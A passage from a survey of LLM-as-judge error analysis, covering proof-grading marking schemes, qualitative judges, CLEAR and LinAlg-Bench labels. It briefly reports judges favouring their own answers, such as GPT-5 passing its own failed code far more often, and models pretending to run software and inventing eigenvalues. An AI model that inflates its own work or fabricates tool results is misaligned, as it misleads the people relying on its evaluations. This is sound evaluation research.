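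Ma and colleagues found that the reference solution added little once the judge had a marking scheme. For five of the six models, the error was slightly lower with the scheme alone. Adding the reference made all six give higher marks, which helped o3 because its marks had been too low.

Their analysis of o3 suggests why the reference solution and marking scheme matter. Without them, o3 gave weak proofs (those with grades of 0 to 2) an average of 1.7 points too many. In one case it gave a Putnam proof 7 points and called it "essentially correct". With them, it found that a central inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. The researchers read the 20 cases in which the two grades differed most, and 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental logical errors.

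These numbers may overstate the benefit of a marking scheme, because the experts had graded with the same schemes as the judges. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 newly written schemes. Its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 with schemes written by Gemini and to 1.20 with schemes it wrote itself. With the reference solution alone, its error was 1.33, so more than half of the apparent benefit disappeared with the new schemes. The smaller benefit is the relevant one for ErrorMap, whose judge also writes its own criteria. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgment while grading, which may have moved their grades closer to the models'.

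RefGrader's results don't have this weakness, because its model wrote schemes that the human graders had not used. Its large gain on MathArena is therefore the best evidence here that a derived scheme helps, despite the difference in prompts.

### Where the benefit shrinks

A newer test found a smaller effect. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which gave them 48 flawed proofs. Models graded these either with nothing but the problem or with a reference solution and MathArena's marking scheme. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered grades:

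QWK = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)² / 49

O_ij counts how often one rater gave grade i and the other gave grade j, and E_ij is the count expected by chance. Because the difference between grades is squared, a four-point disagreement weighs 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Two human experts reached an agreement score of 0.76. With majority votes over 16 attempts, the best model reached 0.53 without the reference solution and marking scheme, and every model stayed below 0.70 even with them. Providing them raised agreement by only 0.06 on average. This small gain is disappointing because the researchers planted each error to match a deduction in the scheme, which should favour a judge that can read it. Some smaller models, including GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without the reference and scheme. According to Ospanov and colleagues, these models often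 couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar limit in *QED-Nano* when they needed a cheap grader for training a small proof-writing model. The Qwen3 models they tried couldn't reliably check every item in a marking scheme. OpenAI's open models did better, and they chose gpt-oss-20b because it graded almost as well as gpt-oss-120b, the judge in ErrorMap.

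The clearest negative result comes from *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025; a different Mahdavi from RefGrader's). A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters judged only whether each proof was correct. Giving it a marking scheme raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct only slightly, from 22.9% to 24.5%. On problems with a numerical answer, the share of accepted solutions that had the right answer rose from 60% to 92%, probably because the scheme included the answer and the judge could compare the two.

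These results are easier to reconcile if a marking scheme mainly helps a capable judge work out how much progress an incomplete proof makes. That task is closer to ErrorMap's than giving a right-or-wrong verdict is, because ErrorMap's judge starts with an answer already marked wrong and has to find the part that failed.

But a judge and an expert can take off the same number of points for different reasons. RefGrader recorded the type and location of each error in the 90 shortlist proofs but compared its graders only on the grades. So the case for ErrorMap's criteria is plausible but indirect.

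### When a solution takes another route

A marking scheme drawn from one solution can penalize a different method. Suppose the reference solution to the pencil question subtracts the boxes first, 24 − 6 = 18, and then multiplies by 15. A model instead calculates 24 × 15 = 360 and 6 × 15 = 90, but then writes 360 − 90 = 280. A judge that applied the criteria literally would find no subtraction of boxes and report the missing step as the first major error. The model's method was sound, and its only mistake was the final subtraction, which should give 270.

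RefGrader tries to avoid this by choosing the reference solution whose main steps are closest to those of the proof being graded. The effect of this matching is unknown because even RefGrader's reference-only version uses it.

When no reference fits, RefGrader's prompt lets the judge accept another route if it yields an equivalent insight, supports the later steps and doesn't contradict the reference. But the prompt also includes this rule: "Incomplete alternative main steps receive no credit, even if the core insight is correct." An unfinished version of the expected step can still earn part of its points, so two equally advanced proofs could get different grades because one used a less common method. This makes the rule a poor fit for error analysis, since failed answers are the most likely to contain unfinished steps.

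Criteria may work better as results to reach than as steps to take. RefGrader tested a scheme based on milestones, which gives credit for proving the same intermediate statement as the reference or an equivalent one. This lowered the average error from 1.49 to 1.26 on the MathArena proofs and from 1.26 to 1.20 on the shortlist. Another version, which gave more points to steps that are harder to think of, had average errors of 1.33 and 1.19 on the same two sets. Combining the two removed the benefit, perhaps because the difficulty of a step depends on the chosen route and a milestone often doesn't.

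Ma and colleagues told their experts not to treat the scheme as a rigid checklist. They also prompted the model to write parallel lists of checkpoints when a problem has several known solutions, and a proof gets the highest score it earns on any one list. The experts who reviewed early schemes still complained that partial credit usually followed the official solution. On one olympiad problem, the official graders awarded points for how strong a bound the student had proved, but the model's scheme awarded them for steps of the official proof. A student who proved a weaker but useful bound in another way might therefore get nothing.

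Telling a judge to be flexible can also increase its error. Ma and colleagues compared an instruction that allowed equivalent methods with one that penalized any departure from the scheme. The strict instruction raised o3's error from 0.96 to 1.10, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.34 to 1.23 and o4-mini's from 1.37 to 1.27. The researchers think that weaker judges need firm rules to stop them from giving too much credit. By contrast, *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, told its human experts to give full credit to any logically complete proof, whatever its method.

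### Credit for steps that a proof only mentions

The opposite mistake is to give credit just because the right words appear. The experts who reviewed the schemes for Ma and colleagues said the most significant problem was that many schemes awarded points for stating a lemma or formula without proving it or showing why it mattered. The list of remarks that earn nothing, which in the polynomial example includes "merely stating theorems", is meant to prevent this.

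Even with a careful scheme, the judge can still fail to check the mathematics. Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions on which ProofGrader's runs had repeatedly missed the expert grade by at least two points. Some of the proofs it graded too highly had the sections and lemmas the scheme called for, but their central claim was false. One relied on a quantity never being negative, although simple counterexamples show that it can be. The judge tended to treat such errors as missing justification, even though they invalidated the argument.

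On ErrorMap's form, the judge records whether a step is present and correct, but not whether the answer justified it. This hardly matters for short calculations, but on a proof benchmark a judge could mark an unproved lemma as correct because the lemma is true.

ProofGrader also gave too little credit about as often as too much. It penalized some solutions for a wrong approach that they abandoned before giving a valid proof. ErrorMap's instruction to find the first major error could cause the same problem.

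Newer judges may be less generous with partial credit. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared two versions of Gemini on the same proofs and marking schemes, using RefGrader's method of grouping solutions and writing a scheme for each group. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 0.34 points higher on average than Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gave partial credit to work that the newer model scored at zero, but also withheld some full marks. The newer model's grades were closer to the human grades on every measure. These differences are another reason to use the same judge for both models in a comparison.

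### Judges that check their own answers

Precise criteria might seem to leave a judge little room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can verify, so that they knew the correct verdict. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a hidden test that the code had to pass. They looked only at criteria that an answer failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as satisfied. They then calculated

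self-preference ratio = (wrong passes for the judge's own answers) / (wrong passes for unrelated models' answers)

where both quantities are rates. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for gpt-oss-120b and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so its mistakes were rare, but they were very heavily concentrated in its own failures. A strong model's bugs may be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues also compared answers of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups and fell to zero in the easiest. The result for gpt-oss-120b is less clear, because its ratio was close to 1 on the hardest answers.

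On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as "no commas", the effect was much smaller and statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges. The researchers also used IFEval to compare judging methods. Favouritism was considerably worse when judges chose between two answers than when they checked criteria, but asking for an overall score did about as well as using criteria. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

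The bias also affects scores when criteria require judgment. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100. This was measured against a majority vote of other models because human verdicts weren't available for the full set.

Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro favored its own proofs even when it had both the marking scheme and the reference solution. It graded them 1.42 points too high on average, compared with 0.45 too high for DeepSeek-R1's proofs and slightly too low for o3's. o3 did the opposite and graded its own proofs too strictly.

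In error analysis, a judge that accepts wrong steps in its own solutions will miss the error or attribute it to a later step. Anyone who uses ErrorMap to compare gpt-oss-120b with other models should therefore repeat the analysis with a judge from another model family.

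## The qualitative judge and CLEAR: explaining errors without a list of criteria

ErrorMap's judge fills in a list of criteria before it names an error. Two other systems from 2025 skip the list and let the judge explain in its own words what is wrong. For one of them, researchers compared the judge's explanations with ones people had written independently.

### A prompt that asks for one issue

In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) give the judge the question, the reference answer, the wrong answer and a short comment on how the benchmark scored it. If the model had searched a collection of documents before answering, they also give the judge the five documents the search returned. They prompt the judge to explain why the scoring method did not accept the answer and to name "ONE, MOST IMPORTANT, SPECIFIC, CLEARLY VISIBLE issue". The judge writes a detailed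 analysis and ends with an error summary of one or two sentences, which is the only part passed to the next stage.

The prompt also states that the problem can be anywhere, including in the question itself. This suits the pencil answer "two hundred and seventy" much better than ErrorMap's instruction to look for a weakness in the model's thinking, because the judge can report that the scoring program required digits. The drawback is that, for almost every failure, the judge can answer "why did the program not accept this?" by saying that the answer differs from the reference. This is true but shallow, and the judge sometimes gives no further explanation.

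### Comparison with 297 human explanations

To test the judge, the researchers took wrong answers from 12 datasets and wrote down the cause of each error themselves. The answers came from open models with 1 to 35 billion parameters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then compared each of the judge's summaries with the human one and decided whether both described the same failure.

The judges that matched the human explanation most often were Qwen2.5-32B (68.7% of cases), GPT-4o (66.3%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (65.0%). The smallest version of Qwen2.5 tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, matched it in 30.7% of cases. GPT-4o's results varied greatly between datasets.

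| Dataset | GPT-4o's matches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turning pizza orders into a formal notation | 32 of 34 | 94% |
| School mathematics | 15 of 17 | 88% |
| Rewriting toxic sentences | 28 of 36 | 78% |
| Questions about course syllabuses | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Factual questions in Russian | 22 of 29 | 76% |
| Questions about meeting transcripts | 18 of 26 | 69% |
| Biomedical questions | 18 of 27 | 67% |
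| English–Russian translation | 25 of 38 | 66% |
| Following instructions | 19 of 34 | 56% |
| Search queries | 5 of 13 | 38% |
| Writing forum | 4 of 13 | 31% |
| Lifestyle forum | 4 of 21 | 19% |

A pizza order has essentially one correct translation into the notation, so a judge can find a missing quantity by comparing two lines of code. The lifestyle questions are much more open-ended. One asks how to reach an old hotel between the runways of Narita airport, and the reference answer is a single piece of advice about a tunnel, but a good answer could look quite different. The annotators also traced some failures to causes that are hard to see in the answer's wording.

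The results on the small datasets deserve little weight. For the syllabus questions, the paper's main results give 78%, but its appendix gives 33%. The paper also gives two different figures for the search queries (38% and 54%) and for the Russian questions (76% and 69%). The counts in the table above add up to 197 of 297, which matches the reported 66.3%, and using the appendix figures would lower this only to 65%.

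Claude's own mistakes add more uncertainty. On a sample of 50 pairs, strong commercial models agreed with a person about whether two explanations matched 85–90% of the time. Suppose that Claude was right 87.5% of the time, whether or not the explanations really matched. If t is the true share of matches, then

0.875t + 0.125(1 − t) = 0.663

which gives t ≈ 0.72. The correction would go the other way if Claude was mostly too lenient, and the researchers don't report which kind of mistake was more common.

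The choice of answers probably matters more. The annotators skipped answers that had several issues, had a reference that seemed wrong, or required expertise they lacked. A judge in real use gets all of these, and they are presumably the hardest to explain. The researchers did make the test harder in one way, by keeping at most eight answers with the same issue per dataset, so the judge couldn't score well just by recognizing one very common failure.

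GPT-4o's 66% is 25 points below ErrorMap's 91%, but this gap doesn't show how much criteria help, because the 91% counts only diagnoses that a meta-judge accepted.

### Where the explanations went wrong

Some of GPT-4o's explanations contradict the scoring rule. For the Russian questions, the program accepted any answer that contained the reference. One answer gave Cristiano Ronaldo's name in English, while the reference had it in Russian, so the program found no match. GPT-4o attributed the error to extra information about Instagram's own account, but extra text can't prevent a match under this rule.

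Claude correctly rejected that explanation but accepted the same mistake in two other published cases, counting both as matches with the annotator's explanation. In one, the answer used an inflected form of the right word. GPT-4o explained that the answer included additional context and was therefore not contained in the reference, which reverses the rule. In the other, the answer wrote a date differently from the reference, and GPT-4o again cited the extra text. Some of the 197 matches are therefore wrong explanations.

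GPT-4o also oversimplified when the cause was unusual. One biomedical question could be read in two ways, and the answer followed one reading while the reference followed the other. GPT-4o reported that the answer lacked the exact term "Leishmania species". This is true and answers the prompt's literal question, but it presents an ambiguous question as a failure of the model. The comment for this dataset included an instruction to assume that the reference answers were correct, which may have led GPT-4o to find the fault in the answer.

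A third problem was with answers cut off by the model's length limit. GPT-4o called one of them "incomplete and misaligned". Chirkova and colleagues consider this correct too, since a cut-off answer is incomplete, and they attribute the mismatch with the annotator's explanation to the subjectivity of the task. But the annotator's explanation is more useful to a developer, because it points to a setting that takes a minute to change, while GPT-4o's suggests that the model didn't know enough. In a biomedical example, GPT-4o described a cut-off answer as "too detailed", and a developer who believed that might lower the limit. The software that runs a model usually records whether an answer hit the limit, so giving the judge that record would probably prevent many of these mistakes.

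### Grouping the explanations one at a time

The system turns the error summaries into a report with a method that the researchers call cumulative:

1. The first summary opens an issue type, with a short name, a description and a count of one.
2. For each later summary, a model looks at the existing types and decides whether one of them fits. The prompt tells it to choose one only if it is "REALLY sure".
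3. If a type fits, its count goes up by one. If none fits, the model writes a new type, leaving out names, dates and anything else that belongs only to the current answer.

For the pencil answers, the summary "took away 6 pencils instead of 6 boxes" might start an error type called "Wrong unit". "Calculated 18 × 5 as 80" doesn't fit that type, so it starts a second one. If the next summary is about a model that subtracted three eggs instead of three cartons, the count for "Wrong unit" rises to two.

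The method never revisits earlier steps, so it can't merge two types that turn out to be the same or split one that has become too broad, as a human analyst would during constant comparison. The order of the summaries can therefore affect the result.

The researchers also grouped the answers by hand and compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The index ignores the names of the groups and looks only at which pairs of answers end up together:

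ARI = (A − E) / (M − E)

A is the number of pairs that both groupings place in the same group. E is the value of A expected by chance for groups of these sizes, and M is the number of same-group pairs in each grouping, averaged over the two. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0, as with Cohen's kappa.

The 27 biomedical answers in the published grouping form 351 pairs. The annotator put both answers in the same group for 74 pairs and GPT-4o did so for 97, with 39 pairs in common. By chance, we would expect 74 × 97 / 351 = 20.4 in common. The mean of 74 and 97 is 85.5, so the ARI is (39 − 20.4) / (85.5 − 20.4), or about 0.29. The report makes the agreement look closer than it is because the two largest groups seem similar. The annotator's has 12 answers that didn't match the reference word for word, and GPT-4o's, "Format Discrepancy Mismatch", has 13, but only nine answers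 are in both.

Even 0.29 is better than usual for this dataset, for which the paper reports 0.08. Across all the real data, the cumulative method reached an average ARI of 0.14 with GPT-4o and 0.13 with Gemini. Putting all the summaries into a single prompt did about as well, with 0.15 and 0.17. Standard clustering programs did worse, at 0.05 or below.

The cumulative method did much better on artificial data, where it scored 0.73. The researchers made this data by having GPT-4o reword a fixed set of known issues many times, so the correct grouping was unambiguous. The method also worked better on large sets than having GPT-4o group everything in one prompt, for which the ARI fell from 1 with 100 summaries to 0.05 with 1,000.

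Wrong explanations account for some of the gap between real and artificial data, because the grouping started from GPT-4o's own summaries. They can't be the main reason in school mathematics, where 15 of 17 explanations matched but the ARI was only 0.04. GPT-4o's types there include "Calculation Error in Financial Estimation" and "Miscalculation in Time Estimation", which partly follow the subject of the word problem. The annotator's explanations describe the mistake, such as a wrong formula or a missing multiplication. If a model tends to leave out the last multiplication in problems about both money and time, GPT-4o's types would split that one weakness in two.

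People might also disagree about how to group the answers. The paper doesn't report how closely two people's groupings of the same answers agree, so it's hard to tell how much of the low ARI is due to the judge.

### CLEAR: critiques without a reference answer

*CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from IBM Research that can also work without a reference answer. The judge writes a critique and gives a score for every answer, right or wrong. In the version that uses a language model to group the critiques, the model shortens them and extracts 3 to 15 recurring issues from up to 150 critiques of answers with less than perfect scores. It then matches each critique to one or more of these issues. The grouping takes about two model calls per answer.

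This makes CLEAR usable where no benchmark exists, for example on a company's own customer questions. But the judge has to detect the failure as well as explain it, and judges without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers. CLEAR can include a reference answer if one exists.

The user can choose between three modes. In general mode, the judge gets a broad prompt and looks for any issues. In task-specific mode, the user supplies some criteria, but the judge may add other issues. In static mode, the judge checks only for issues on the user's list.

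The choice of mode can completely change the results. The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge to analyze answers from Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, to technical support questions in the TechQA dataset.

| Issue reported | General mode | Task-specific mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 18.5% |
| Missing details (the most common issue in both) | 36.3% | 59.6% |
| Unsupported or speculative information | not listed | 31.8% |
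| Incomplete or abrupt ending | 3.5% | not listed |

With the same model and questions, the share of answers without an issue fell by about 33 percentage points. The criteria drew the judge's attention to invented information, which matters a lot in technical support. General mode found the abrupt endings, a kind of fault that GPT-4o had misdescribed in the test by Chirkova and colleagues. A user who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a system should probably run general mode first. The percentages are weak evidence of how good the answers are, because the researchers didn't compare them with a human error analysis.

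Changing only the grouping tool also had a large effect. In task-specific mode, the share of TechQA answers without an issue was 4.5%, 8.3% or 18.5%, depending on which of three tools sorted the critiques. The tool that gave 4.5% stayed very close to the wording of individual critiques. On school mathematics, it produced the issue "The calculation in step 7 is incorrect" and attached it to 11.2% of the answers.

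Yehudai and colleagues acknowledge that CLEAR identifies recurring errors but not their causes. For example, it can report that a model often states falsehoods, but not whether the model lacked the knowledge, retrieved the wrong document or reasoned badly.

The main evidence that CLEAR is useful comes from 12 practitioners and researchers, who explored its results on three datasets and rated it from 1 to 5. On average, they gave it 4.33 for its potential to reveal issues they would have overlooked, 4.25 for both saving time and improving on their current practice, and 3.83 for trustworthiness. With 12 people, the gap between 4.33 and 3.83 is only six points in total, so it is weak evidence by itself that they had reservations about the tool. Their comments support it, though, as some found the issues vague or couldn't tell which were most serious. Three quarters of the 12 were still inspecting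 errors by hand, which made it easier for the tool to save them time. The ratings also don't measure whether the explanations were right, because the participants weren't checking them against a known cause.

### Newer judges

The judges in both of these tests are now old. CLEAR's successor, *Agentic CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, 2026), used stronger judges on traces of agents that search the web and use tools. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b (the model that ErrorMap uses) wrote free-form critiques of 117 traces in which people had already marked errors by category. Claude Opus 4.6 matched each recurring issue to these categories, and the researchers checked the matches.

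They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is high only if the judge finds most of the marked categories and reports few others. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common categories dominate it, while macro-F1 gives every category equal weight.

| Method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the four most common categories | 0.459 | 0.199 |
| Guess at random, at the human rates | 0.342 | 0.288 |
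| gpt-oss-120b | 0.427 | 0.374 |
| GPT-5 | 0.497 | 0.459 |

GPT-5 barely beat the fixed guess on micro-F1, and gpt-oss-120b did worse than the guess. Both did much better on macro-F1, so their critiques helped find the rarer errors. These figures also count issues that only partly overlap with a category. With full matches alone, gpt-oss-120b's macro-F1 was 0.261, below random guessing.

The test is coarse because every trace with a given issue received all the categories matched to that issue, so a correct critique could count as an error if the match was too broad. But the two judges also differed from each other, even on the same behavior. GPT-5's descriptions of issues were about twice as long and more often concerned faulty logic or missing checks. Those from gpt-oss-120b were more generic and tended to concern operational problems such as redundant searches.

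The most recent result is more encouraging, although its judge chose from a fixed list. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and GPT-5.6 Sol used 17 error codes to label agents' traces on reasoning tasks. The model's average κ with the two people was 0.54, and the two people's κ with each other was 0.47. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. If people agree only this well when they share a list, we shouldn't expect a judge that writes freely to match one person's explanation every time, which makes two thirds look less poor.

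### Criteria written without a reference

*Agentic CLEAR* also offers some evidence on whether a free-form explanation loses much by leaving out criteria. In one version, the judge wrote criteria from the task description and checked the trace against each one. In another, it gave the whole trace an overall score. The researchers measured how well each score separated successful runs from failed ones using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one (0.5 is chance level).

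The overall score did better than the criteria in 13 of 14 comparisons. With GPT-5 on a set of programming tasks, the overall score had an AUC of 0.80 and the criteria 0.52. Yehudai and colleagues found a clear reason for the criteria's poor performance on a customer service benchmark. In many tasks, the agent was supposed to refuse the request, but the judge saw only the request and wrote criteria that rewarded the agent for fulfilling it. ErrorMap's judge should be less prone to this, since it usually has correct answers to draw its criteria from. The comparisons also measure how well each method predicts success, and criteria that predict it badly could still help a judge explain errors.

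Criteria seem most likely to help when an answer omits something. Li and colleagues included pairs in which one answer left out a necessary qualification. On a subset of pairs that had misled at least one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 89.7%, but it preferred the complete answer only 59.2% of the time when the difference was an omission. A judge that simply reads an answer has no text to object to when something is missing. ErrorMap's form makes the judge look for each required item, although it can still overlook one, as it did in the Stalin example.

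## LinAlg-Bench and programming editorials: choosing from a fixed set of labels

Most of the judges described so far write their own labels, so κ can't measure how well they agree with people. κ can be used if the judge has to choose from a fixed list, but then somebody must decide in advance what can go wrong. This is easiest in a narrow subject where every step can be checked, such as linear algebra, the subject of *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026).

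LinAlg-Bench has 660 problems about 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5 matrices. The easiest tasks only require copying entries. The hardest require finding determinants (a single number calculated from all the entries) and eigenvalues (the solutions of an equation that the model has to build from a determinant). Ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked without tools and got 1,156 of 6,600 answers wrong.

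### From the solution to the first wrong value

The judge is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On every task except eigenvalues, it solves the problem itself before it reads the wrong answer. It then follows the model's working until it reaches the first wrong value, records the step, describes the error and chooses a label. Any wrong value counts, which leaves less room for interpretation than in ErrorMap, where the judge has to decide which flaw is "major".

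The researchers trust the judge's own solutions because Gemini was also one of the ten tested models and made no mistakes on these tasks. However, it solved only half of the 4×4 eigenvalue problems and none of the 5×5 ones, so for eigenvalue problems the judge receives the correct eigenvalues from SymPy, a program for exact algebra. The eigenvalues determine the equation that the model should have built, so the judge can in principle check the intermediate steps, but that takes a lot of arithmetic. Eigenvalue problems account for 591 of the 1,156 wrong answers, so the judge had a certified final answer without certified working for slightly more than half of the wrong answers.

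The judge chooses from ten main labels.

| Label | Meaning | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model gives up the calculation or invents results | 436 |
| Sign error | Right size, wrong sign | 270 |
| Arithmetic | Wrong size | 223 |
| Input transcription | The model miscopies the matrix before calculating | 70 |
| Method failure | The algorithm is wrong from the first step | 59 |
| Truncation | The response stops without a final answer | 21 |
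| Unmapped | None of the other labels fits | 21 |
| Formatting mismatch | All values are right but the format is wrong | 19 |
| Memory loss | The model later recalls a correct value wrongly | 9 |
| Carry-down error | The model miscopies a correct value into the next step | 3 |

The other 25 answers have labels that apply only to eigenvalues. "Formatting mismatch" would fit the pencil answer "two hundred and seventy". No label on this list clearly fits 354, the answer from the model that subtracted pencils instead of boxes, because matrix problems rarely include a story that a model could misread.

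### Telling a sign error from an arithmetic error

A judge could easily describe the same mistake as a sign error in one answer and as a calculation error in the next. Agarwal and colleagues prevent this with their Magnitude Rule. If the wrong value and the correct value differ only in sign, the label is "sign error"; otherwise it is "arithmetic".

As an invented example, the 2×2 matrix with rows (3, 5) and (2, −4) has determinant 3 × (−4) − 5 × 2 = −12 − 10 = −22. Three models might get this wrong in the following ways.

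| Working | First wrong value | Label from that value | Label from the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 − 10 = 22 | 22 instead of −22 | Sign error | Sign error |
| 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 instead of −12 | Sign error | Arithmetic |
| −12 − 15 = −27 | 15 instead of 10 | Arithmetic | Arithmetic |

The middle row shows why it matters which values the judge compares. The model's only mistake was a lost minus sign, but it changed the size of the result from 22 to 2. The judge's instructions refer to the "wrong answer", which could mean the final one, but most of the published examples compare values within the working. In one, GPT-4o calculated 0 × (−2) − 5 × (−5) as −25 instead of 25.

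The label in another published example breaks the rule under either reading. While simplifying a matrix, Qwen2.5-72B added a multiple of one row to another when it should have subtracted it. It got −1/5 instead of 31/5, which implies that it calculated 3 + (−16/5) instead of 3 − (−16/5). The values differ in size, so the rule requires "arithmetic". The published label is "sign error", with the subtype "operation direction", which fairly describes the cause.

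Adding instead of subtracting nearly always changes the size of a result, so most of the 23 answers with this subtype probably break the rule too. If all of them moved to "arithmetic", that label would rise from 223 answers to 246, and the sign label would fall from 270 to 247. The same mistakes would then suggest that models struggle about equally with signs and arithmetic, rather than more with signs.

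### Checking the labels

Gemini then reviews each label in a separate call. This call includes the label, the model's response and a question written for that label, but not the first call's reasoning. For example, the question for "method failure" requires Gemini to confirm that the algorithm was wrong from the first step. Gemini can confirm the label, replace it or flag the case for review, and a replacement becomes the final label. The two calls agreed on about 83% of the answers. As with ErrorMap's meta-judge, this agreement isn't independent, and here both calls also use the same Gemini model.

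The paper describes the last stage differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, an automated "Meta-Auditor" resolves disagreements. In the appendix, people read batches of disagreements and used them to improve the definitions, for example by splitting a single label for copying errors into "input transcription" and "carry-down error".

To validate the final labels, the researchers labelled 593 answers by hand. The judge's labels matched theirs for all 42 answers on 3×3 matrices, 96.7% of 183 answers on 4×4 matrices and 89.7% of 368 on 5×5 matrices, or 92.6% overall. They don't report κ, but if the hand-labelled 5×5 answers had the same mix of labels as all 5×5 failures, chance agreement would be about 0.29 and κ about 0.85. That is far better than anything the free-form judges achieved, partly because a wrong number is easier to point to than a weak argument. The labellers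 had also written the definitions, so outsiders would probably agree with the judge less often.

Agreement was also uneven across labels. The researchers' rule was to exclude a label at any matrix size where the two Gemini calls agreed less than 70% of the time, but they didn't apply it consistently. They kept "arithmetic" when agreement fell to 68.3% on 4×4 matrices, and "input transcription" and "method failure" when it fell to about 68% on 5×5 matrices. The percentages for hallucinations and sign errors are more reliable because agreement on those labels was always above 80%.

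### What the labels showed

The main result is that models failed differently on larger matrices. Sign errors fell from 33% of failures on 3×3 matrices to 17% on 5×5 matrices, while hallucinations rose from 17% to 47%. The mix of tasks also changed, so these totals could be misleading, but readers can use the paper's counts to look at each hard task separately.

| Task | Wrong answers | Sign errors | Hallucinations |
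|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant, 4×4 | 101 | 83% | 0% |
| Determinant, 5×5 | 265 | 34% | 27% |
| Eigenvalues, 3×3 | 72 | 33% | 19% |
| Eigenvalues, 4×4 | 223 | 14% | 46% |
| Eigenvalues, 5×5 | 296 | 3% | 80% |

The shift appears within both tasks, so the mix of tasks doesn't fully explain it. (The paper gives two counts of sign errors for 5×5 determinants, and the lower one would make that figure 30%.) In a typical hallucination, the model wrote that the calculation was complex, pretended to run software it didn't have, and made up the eigenvalues.

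The judge also recorded which method each model used for determinants. The method was linked to success on 5×5 matrices, but an experiment showed that it wasn't the main cause. Models that stuck to cofactor expansion, which breaks a determinant into many smaller ones, mostly failed, while most of the successful models used Gaussian elimination, which needs far fewer operations. But when Agarwal and colleagues told five of the failing models to use elimination on problems they had got wrong, the models solved only 9 of 174, and Mistral Large accounted for seven of those.

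Gemini, the judge, labelled 9 of its own 30 failures on 5×5 eigenvalues as hallucinations (30%), compared with 228 of the other models' 266 (86%). On 4×4 eigenvalues, the gap was small, at 40% for Gemini and 46% for the others. Gemini may really have failed differently on the larger problems, or it may have favoured its own answers when judging, as Pombal and colleagues found with other judges.

### A wrong plan or faulty code

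In a programming contest, a program must pass hidden tests within time and memory limits. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) separates bad algorithms from coding mistakes by having the model first write an editorial, a solution plan in ordinary language like those contest organisers publish after a contest. The model then writes code from this plan. An LLM judge assesses only the plan, and the hidden tests assess the code.

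The researchers also gave models the organisers' expert plans. Across 19 models and 83 problems, models solved an average of 23.2% of problems without a plan, 23.1% with their own plans and 37.7% with expert plans. Hadhoud and colleagues attribute the failures that remain with expert plans to implementation. That is mostly reasonable, but expert plans are often terse and assume the reader knows the usual contest techniques, so a model might also have misunderstood the plan.

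Gemini 3 Pro is the judge. It receives the problem, the expert's plan and the model's plan, and decides whether the model's algorithm would solve every valid input within the limits. If so, it records whether the approach is the same as the expert's or different, which gives a valid alternative a label of its own. If not, it chooses one of four reasons:

| Reason | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | The main idea can't solve the whole problem |
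| Correct algorithm but incorrect approach | The idea is sound, but a mistake in the details breaks it |
| Suboptimal but correct algorithm | The results are right, but the method is too slow or needs too much memory |
| Suboptimal and wrong algorithm | The method is both too slow and wrong |

The judge also rates severity as "completely wrong", "major edits needed" or "minor edits needed".

Even an expert can find it hard to separate these reasons. For the problem Dependency Flood, GPT-5's plan counted paths through a network in one direction but not the other. The expert labelled this "wrong algorithm" but rated the plan as needing only minor edits. "Correct algorithm but incorrect approach" would have been just as defensible, yet a judge that chose it would have been counted as disagreeing with the expert.

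### Agreement with one expert

One expert, a medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics, labelled 22 plans by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for 11 problems. The expert judged 15 correct, and 12 of those led to programs that passed. Of the other three programs, two were too slow and one crashed, so these were good plans with faulty code. None of the seven incorrect plans led to a passing program.

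| What the judge had to decide | Plans | Matches with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Same approach as the expert's plan, or different | 15 | 11 (73%) |
| Reason for being incorrect | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| Severity | 7 | 3 (43%) |

Agreement on correctness was good (κ = 0.611). Hadhoud and colleagues describe agreement on the reason as moderate. Agreement on severity was low (κ = 0.152), and they treat that label as exploratory.

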